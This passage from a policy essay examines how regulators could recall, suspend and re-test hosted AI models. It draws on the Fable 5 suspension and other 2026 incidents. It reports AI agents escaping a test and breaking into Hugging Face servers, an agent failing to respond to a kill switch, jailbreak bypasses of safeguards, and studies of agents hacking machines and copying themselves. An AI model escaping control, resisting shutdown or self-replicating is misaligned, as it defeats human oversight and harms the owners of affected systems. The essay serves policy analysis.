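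A bigger problem is that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability. The NRC instead considers a single harm, core damage, and ranks events by how likely it was. A model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people would cause 36 deaths on average, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 would cause 10. Yet the first would fall below the threshold of 50 even if the deaths were certain. Whether the second qualifies depends on whether a judge or minister thinks a 1 in 1,000 risk is "imminent".

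Legislators could instead let the authority act when the expected harm exceeds the burden of the measure it orders, and require it to publish its estimates. This rule would be harder to apply than a fixed number, and officials would have wide discretion as long as the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten. A fixed threshold might still be sensible for the most drastic orders. For measures that impose little burden, such as a demand for logs, a threshold mostly prevents the authority from investigating an event that might turn out to be serious.

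### Acting on what a model can do

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill at which a developer promises to add safeguards. It can trigger action before any incident, because a test can reveal the skill in a model before anyone uses that skill.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two such levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

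The weakness of the companies' thresholds is that each developer writes its own, runs the test and can change what it promised to do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A regulator could adopt the companies' thresholds and bar the companies from revising them, but it would then have to keep the tests up to date itself.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would take a first step by requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, as well as incidents, within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable findings would include the ability to support attacks on critical infrastructure and signs that a model can speed up AI development by itself. Commerce would have to notify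 congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, a duty to report is more suitable than a recall, because a dangerous capability isn't necessarily a defect. The authority could respond by testing the model's safeguards, restricting access or asking for closer monitoring.

### Applying the triggers to the events of 2026

The table shows how each trigger would probably have applied to events in 2026 if the proposals had been law. The shutdown entry comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which gives no source for its account of an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch until someone intervened manually.

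| Event | Kill Switch Act: order | FRONTIER Act: report or suspension | Anthropic's draft: court order | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Doubtful, because it began in a test | Report; suspension unlikely | Unlikely | Strong evidence of hacking skill |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Unclear whether its task was a test | Probably a report | Unlikely | Weaker evidence |
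| Anthropic's models enter three organisations during tests | Doubtful, because of the tests | Probably a report | Unlikely | Evidence of hacking skill |
| Meta's and Google's models enter organisations during tests | Doubtful, because of the tests | Probably a report | Unlikely | Evidence of hacking skill |
| OpenAI's agent fails to respond to a kill switch | Yes, if it interfered with the order outside a test | Probably a report | Unlikely | No, because the problem is control, not skill |
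| GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level | No | Suspension only if catastrophe was impending | Only if a judge found the risk imminent | Yes |

The court order is unlikely in most rows because nothing suggests that deaths or a billion dollars of damage were imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the recent incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. That threshold may be right for a power to halt a model altogether, but an authority with no other power could not have ordered anyone to secure a test, even after repeated break-ins.

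Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, yet the bill might not cover that attack. The bill covers four kinds of incident, but only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and the bill says it must take place in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could still claim that exclusion.

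Excluding tests makes sense because developers use them to provoke bad behaviour and correct it, and they would do less of this if any failure could lead to a shutdown. The drafters could keep that protection and still cover the break-ins by ending the exclusion when a model reaches a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. In Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, the exception for evaluations applies only to deception, so a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it began in a test.

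The Kill Switch Act has another gap. It covers only developers that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, the law would not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model. Nor would it cover any newly released model, which would have earned nothing the year before. Developers would retire many of these models before the law covered them. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, but Congress could avoid the problem by counting the developer's revenue from all its models.

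### When a report can lead to a shutdown

The Kill Switch Act requires developers to report, within 15 days, the same incidents that allow the Secretary to shut their systems down. A company that reports one therefore supplies the evidence for an order against itself. The bill keeps these reports confidential and lets the Secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. Still, a company that finds an ambiguous entry in its logs has a reason not to investigate much further.

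Aviation's solution only partly transfers to AI. A pilot mainly fears a penalty, which the FAA can waive without making flying less safe. A developer probably fears a suspension more than a fine, and an authority can't promise never to suspend a dangerous model. Anonymity is also harder to protect, because NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies could have filed a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test.

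An authority could make developers less afraid to report by usually choosing responses that cost them little. It could promise not to fine a developer for a near miss it reported promptly, while keeping the power to order a repair. The promise shouldn't cover a company that hid an incident or ignored an earlier warning. Moran's bill would help in a smaller way by letting developers file an early report and add details later, so they wouldn't have to wait until their lawyers understood everything.

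The authority would also need ways to learn about incidents that companies don't disclose. Nuclear plants must report failures even though the reports can lead to enforcement, and NRC inspectors may find what a plant leaves out, as they did with one precursor in 2024. Outside evaluators could find some of the incidents that AI companies leave out. Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again might still hesitate to report its client.

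Engineers inside the companies will often be the first to know about a hazard. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under a near-miss system, these engineers could report directly to a body that has no power to punish their employer, as pilots report to NASA. That body could warn other developers about the hazard at once, and give the company's name to the authority only when the danger was serious enough to justify an order.

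## Ordering and carrying out a recall of a hosted model

Once an authority has grounds for an order, it has to decide what the developer must do. A carmaker usually repairs or replaces a part, but the developer of a hosted model has more choices because every request goes through servers it controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups these choices into five types.

| What the developer restricts | Examples | What legitimate users may lose |
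|---|---|---|
| Users | Ban certain accounts, or admit only approved customers | Access, if they are wrongly banned or not on the list |
| Amount of use | Cap the number of requests per hour | Speed and scale |
| Capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or limit how far the model can act by itself | Some useful answers and features |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing | Particular products built on the model |
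| Everything | Take the model off the market, or delete it | The whole service |

A developer can combine several of these. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that lets customers send more requests per hour, and somebody uses the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to invent tricks faster than a second company can block them. That company considers keeping its own model open to approved customers but shuts it down completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

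O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance who can order a correction, reserve the right in their contracts to make one, and arrange a fallback for customers, such as an older model. A recall statute could require these preparations, since a fallback for a customer such as a hospital can't be arranged at short notice.

### Speed, and the cost to people who rely on the model

A hosted recall can take only hours, and it can be selective. A developer could switch off one feature for the public but leave it on for vetted security companies. But the order has to reach every company that runs the model. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

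The same speed makes a shutdown harsher than most vehicle recalls. Drivers can often keep using a recalled car until a garage repairs it, but a company that has built its product on a model loses the model immediately. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that more customers rely on, and an authority would probably be reluctant too.

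### The suspension of Fable 5

The first large test came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter's main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a licence to export either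 model or make it available to any foreign person anywhere.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown about seven hours after the letter arrived. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wrote in an analysis that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

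Nationality was a strange basis for a safety order, because an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Both oddities come from export law, which controls who receives a technology and has no test for whether a product is defective.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The company thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

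Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

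If they are right, the order prevented very little harm and took a useful tool away from defenders. But Anthropic had a stake in what its tests found. Its first statement described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and didn't mention the exploit code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports of a more serious bypass that unlocked the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. The government didn't publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

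Officials have defended the decision. An anonymous official told Politico that the White House turned to export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it, and said the law didn't require them to.

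### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

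In the letter that Ghaffary and Eastland quote in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. In its announcement, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

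The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer can't tell what it would have to do to get a model back into service. OpenAI apparently wanted to avoid a similar order, and at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump had created a voluntary process for sharing models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

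*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" is a licensing term. If the government can withdraw any model without publishing its reasons, a cautious developer will ask permission before release, whatever the law calls the process.

### Legal powers to order a recall

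It is doubtful that export law allowed the order. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce didn't already have it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is hard to say Anthropic has released its technology to a user who gets answers from the model but never sees its weights. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

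No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. According to TechSpot, the company claimed that each day without Fable 5 made it less able to survive, although the model had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

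Article 93 of the EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

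The Commission also has investigative powers. Under Article 91 it can demand documents, provided it states its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. Under Article 92 it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require the developer to give them access, including to source code. Its AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer before requesting a measure, and the developer can offer commitments. This process is closer to NHTSA's sequence of inquiry, analysis and order than to Lutnick's letter.

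Article 93 is unclear about how quickly the Commission can order a recall in an emergency. It requires an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could read that as permission to act within a day, or as a reason to investigate for months first. There is little past practice to go by, because the power took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a month after Fable 5 returned.

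### Due process for an emergency order

An emergency order has to come before a full hearing, so the law should limit what the authority can do in the meantime. The Atlantic Council proposes published criteria, a written finding, notice, appeal and an expiry date, none of which the Fable 5 order had.

The criteria for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards could start from a draft scale that Anthropic published after the suspension. Assessors score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

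By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score 0. Anthropic wrote the scale and benefits from that score, so an authority would have to do its own scoring. Comparison with GPT-5.5 would not excuse Fable 5, because the authority could order OpenAI to correct GPT-5.5 too, but comparison with Kimi K2.7 might.

In its written finding, the authority should state what the defect is, what harm it expects, and why a milder correction wouldn't be enough. It can publish the finding and keep the details of the bypass confidential. The Atlantic Council would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which is too strict because an authority that had just learned of a bypass capable of disabling a power grid would have to wait for somebody to use it.

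Even a few hours' notice gives the developer a chance to propose a narrower remedy. Fable 5 was already designed to pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Commerce might have let Anthropic send Opus 4.8 every request to look for software flaws until the new filter was ready, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. This might not have worked, because the bypass had worked by evading Anthropic's filters, but Commerce would have had to explain in a written finding why it rejected the option.

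The developer should have to comply first and appeal later, with a decision due within days. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the burden of proof should also stay with the government throughout. Customers like Legion should be able to appeal too. They may have more reason to appeal than the developer, which has to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next model.

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 suspension. An initial limit of seven days would have required Commerce to justify the suspension by 19 June. Requiring new evidence is also a mistake, because a developer that had repaired nothing could get its model back by waiting for the order to expire. To renew an order, the authority should have to show that the defect is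 still there, which it can do by repeating the original test.

### Checking that the repair works

Testers should begin by making the old version fail. If they can't reproduce the failure, they learn nothing when the repaired version passes.

They then try the same technique on the new version. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters a great deal, because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

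1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10% per account. An authority should therefore test the filter together with the developer's other safeguards, and measure what a persistent attacker can get before the developer stops him.

A repair can also be too specific, because a filter trained on the reported technique may miss close variations. The authority should ask new testers to look for these, and should keep some of its tests secret so that the developer can't train the filter to pass them. It also needs to run many tests, because even 300 failed attempts would rule out only a success rate above about 1%.

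The repair may also cause harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Suppose a model gets 10 million programming requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A new filter stops 99 of those attacks instead of 50, but also blocks an extra 1% of innocent requests, or about 100,000 a day. If each blocked request costs a user 50 cents in lost time, the repair costs $50,000 a day, or roughly $1,000 for each additional attack it stops. That is worth the money if the attacks threaten hospitals, but not if the attackers could have gotten the same help from a weaker model.

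How much the authority has to retest depends on the kind of repair. Adding a separate filter leaves the model itself unchanged, but retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the defect, so after retraining testers should also repeat the main safety tests. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is the easiest repair to check because people have already used that version. However, Anthropic had no earlier public model as capable as Fable 5 to return to.

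Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the whole model had to be withdrawn. But the public learned of their opinion from the company they were checking, and an authority should publish its own results.

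Testing a model before it returns can't fully show whether the fix works. NHTSA had to open a second inquiry to find out whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. An AI authority could first restore the model to a small share of users and compare its failure rate with the old version's. It could then repeat the secret tests a month or two later, when attackers have had time to adapt.

### A checklist for a recall order

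An order to correct or withdraw a hosted model should state:

- the versions and services it covers, including any that cloud companies run and any that the developer uses internally
- the defect, the evidence for it and the published criterion it meets, with dangerous details in a confidential annex
- the harm the authority expects if the developer does nothing, allowing for what people could do with products beyond the authority's reach
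- the correction it requires, and why a narrower one would not be enough
- which customers keep access, and what the others can use instead
- when the order takes effect, and how the developer responded to the authority's notice
- which logs and model versions the developer must preserve
- the tests a repaired model has to pass, who will run them, and how soon after the developer submits the repair
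- how the developer and its customers can appeal, and the date by which they will get a decision
- when the order expires, and what the authority must show to renew it
- when the authority will check the repair again after the model returns, and what it will publish.

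## Dealing with harms that a recall cannot undo

A recall can fail even if the developer obeys the order at once. Other people may hold copies of the model that nobody can retrieve. The harm may also have already happened, or may continue without the model. For example, a criminal who uses a hosted model to steal a hospital's passwords in March still has them after the authority withdraws the model in April.

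### Copies that nobody can retrieve

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of two WizardLM-2 models and deleted them within hours. The WizardLM team apologised on Hugging Face, saying it had accidentally missed a required toxicity test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* confirms that a commercial host was still offering the larger model after the withdrawal. Those who copied or redistributed the models probably did nothing wrong, because the team had published them under a licence that lets anyone do so.

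WizardLM-2 is good evidence of how fast copies spread, but not of how much harm they do. The researchers had skipped a test rather than discovered a danger, and the models were much weaker than today's frontier models.

An authority could order websites and cloud companies to remove public copies of a model, which would stop casual users but leave private copies running. It could also forbid companies to use the model, though such a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions reports that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

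The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a corrected version. Most users will want the correction if the defect is bad medical advice, but criminals will keep the old version if the defect is that the model helps people break into computers. They can also remove a model's safeguards themselves, often easily. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

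Stolen weights create a similar problem. If the thief keeps his copy secret, fewer people can misuse it than if the developer had published it. But the authority may not find out about the theft, and the thief could steal the most capable model in the world. Withdrawing the developer's version afterwards would take it from lawful customers but leave the thief with his copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons why frontier AI may need its own rules.

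### How long a capability stays behind closed servers

Suppose an authority withdraws a hosted model because it is too good at hacking. Criminals lose access to that skill only until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

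AISI measured hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also evaluated GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a later estimate for its successor.

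| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The best available since January 2026 | Varies | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
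| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 (tested by October 2026) | The best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The longest one it describes would take a human expert about 20 hours and has 32 steps. None of the simulated networks had defenders trying to stop the attack.

The real gap may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese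 model whose weights were about to become public, performed significantly worse than the newest closed models.

NHTSA took 28 months from opening its Autopilot investigation to reach a recall. If an authority spent that long investigating a new hosted model's hacking skills, and open-weight models lagged hosted ones by four to seven months, equally skilled open-weight models would have been available for 21 to 24 months before it acted. An investigation that long could not keep the capability out of criminals' hands.

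But many defects aren't capabilities, so the lag before open-weight models catch up doesn't matter for them. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, its users benefited regardless of what open-weight models could do. An authority can also act faster than the 28 months NHTSA took. NHTSA had to establish a pattern in road crashes, but testers can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous skill in an afternoon. The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release. If the lag is four to seven months, an order one month after release could keep a capability from most criminals for another three to six.

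AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Withdrawing a model from everybody would waste some of that time, so an authority should usually let trusted defenders keep it, unless the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

### Harms that continue without the model

A released pathogen, a compromised network and an AI system running outside its developer's control could all keep doing damage after a recall. The evidence for these risks varies widely.

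If someone released an engineered virus that spread between people, withdrawing the model that helped design it wouldn't stop the outbreak. In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company banned and reported the accounts. This is a reason for concern, but "could support" may also describe much legitimate biology, and it doesn't mean that anybody built a weapon.

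A would-be attacker also needs to make experiments work in a laboratory. The leading models of 2025 were very good at answering long written questions about biology, but fell far short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Newer models may have closed some of that gap. The evidence that AI makes a pandemic more likely is therefore suggestive at best, but a pandemic could do so much harm that even a small increase in the risk would matter.

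The spread of open-weight models could also hide warning signs. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. Z.ai receives no logs from private copies.

The evidence is much stronger for compromised networks, because AI systems have already broken into them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. Switching off an agent doesn't close the accounts it has opened or make the passwords it has copied secret again. Someone has to search every affected machine and replace every exposed password.

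AI is also speeding up attacks on known software flaws. When a company repairs a flaw, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. In Anthropic's tests of this task, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security repairs. It also built 8 attacks on Windows that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On Windows, the first sign of success came after 31 minutes and the slowest complete attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

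An authority can't restrict this skill to closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published the repaired code but hadn't yet sent users the update. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two cases from 2026 in which attackers exploited a flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, though it doesn't establish that they used AI.

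An AI system running outside its developer's control could be harder to stop than a human hacker if it kept copying itself to new machines. The evidence from 2025 was mixed. *RepliBench* tested five frontier models on 86 tasks and found that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. *SOCK* (2025) cites earlier studies that reported AI systems copying themselves without human help, but in its own tests, models had trouble keeping track of what they were doing and making decisions when several agents worked together.

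By May 2026, models were much better at copying themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into vulnerable computers on a test network and start a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 81%. A small open-weight Qwen model succeeded in 33% using a single data-centre chip. Each successful copy could then attack another machine without human help.

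Whether such a chain grows depends on how many machines each copy attacks and how often it succeeds. At a 33% success rate, a copy that attacked four suitable machines would produce about 1.3 new copies on average, enough for the chain to grow. At 1%, each copy would have to attack more than 100 suitable machines for the chain to grow. The real success rate is probably much lower than in the experiment, because the researchers chose machines with known weaknesses. Many computers also aren't powerful enough to run a capable model.

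The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out two further limits. Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The researchers also instructed the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would do this unprompted. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't currently spread this way because it needs too much computing power. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also attract attention.

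The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the matter either. The agents escaped the isolation of their test, but OpenAI still ran the models behind them and could switch them off. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy of the weights got out, though it concedes that such a leak isn't all that likely. It seems sensible for an investigator to check for one after any escape.

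Criminals pose a more immediate version of the problem. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it instructions for an agent that would look for new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Using strangers' models let them avoid both paying for access and the account bans that a developer could impose. If an owner switched off a hijacked model, the attackers could move to another.

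Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so we can't tell from it how well the agent worked, but it does show that people are trying to run agents that no developer can shut down. The evidence that an AI system would escape and sustain itself without human help remains weak.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case for worrying less about what a recall can't retrieve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes the world as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is usually much slower than developers improve their models, so society has time to adapt.

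Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a polite email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email service can check who sent the message and where its links lead. Such a defence works whichever model wrote the message, so it keeps working after someone publishes or steals a better one. They call this approach resilience and contrast it with trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think is hard to enforce and makes society depend too heavily on a few companies not making mistakes.

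Building defences is a serious answer to the problem of copies. If open-weight models will have a capability within months, society needs defences against it even if every recall succeeds. But the argument holds only if harm has to pass through a stage that is slow, or at least one that defenders can strengthen in time.

That holds well for a pathogen until somebody releases it. An attacker needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and may spend months on failed experiments. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, whichever model helped to choose them. An early recall might also help if the attacker still needs a hosted model to work out why an experiment failed.

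Once a pathogen is released, it can spread faster than defenders can respond. If infections doubled every five days, 100 cases would become about 410,000 in 60 days. The first covid vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and better ventilation would reduce the damage, and would also help against natural pandemics. But governments have to pay for them years in advance, and the deaths they fail to prevent are irreversible. These defences are therefore worth funding, but they are a poor reason to worry less about a model that gives real help with a pathogen.

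With networks, delays in installing updates can help the attacker. Organisations often have to test an update before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require them to stop work for a while. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after they come out. If attackers need three weeks to develop an attack from an update, they can exploit the flaw it fixes for nine days. If AI cuts those three weeks to six hours, they can exploit it for almost 30. The hospital would have to install updates about three times as fast to get back to nine days of exposure.

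Defenders can also use AI to work faster. In a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. These companies have a commercial interest in the question, but Hugging Face did have to use an open-weight model to investigate the attack, which supports their argument. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations might use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor.

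Some defences don't depend on winning that race. A hospital with separate backups can restore its records, and one that keeps its scanners on a different network from its email limits what an intruder can reach. Software companies could also wait to publish repairs until users can install them, which would remove the opportunity that GLM-5.3 exploited. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here because an organisation can recover from most intrusions if it has prepared. But a hospital can't undo the theft of patient records or the death of a patient while its computers were down.

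Resilience probably also works against the kind of escaped AI system that is plausible today. Such a system would need powerful chips, electricity and network access, all of which belong to somebody. Owners can notice when a machine is working unusually hard, and cloud companies can suspend the accounts the system uses. Securing the unprotected servers that Symantec's attackers were looking for would hinder both human criminals and escaped agents.

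The argument would weaken if agents could find new machines faster than owners cleaned the old ones. Unlike a person running a criminal operation, a self-copying agent doesn't need to sleep and can't be arrested, and if owners cleaned 99 machines out of 100, it could start again from the one they missed. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on human systems being slow, but that would help little in this case, because the agent would be spreading through computers faster than the people responsible for them could respond.

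A recall authority can help build resilience in all three cases through measures that go beyond restricting the model itself. When it learns of a dangerous capability, it could warn the organisations most exposed to it and tell them how long they probably have before an open-weight model has the same capability. It could also order a developer to give software companies early access to a model that finds flaws, or to pass an investigator's evidence to the owners of machines its agents had entered. These orders would still be useful after copies of the model had spread, when an order to withdraw it would achieve very little.

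## Making later penalties influence developers before release

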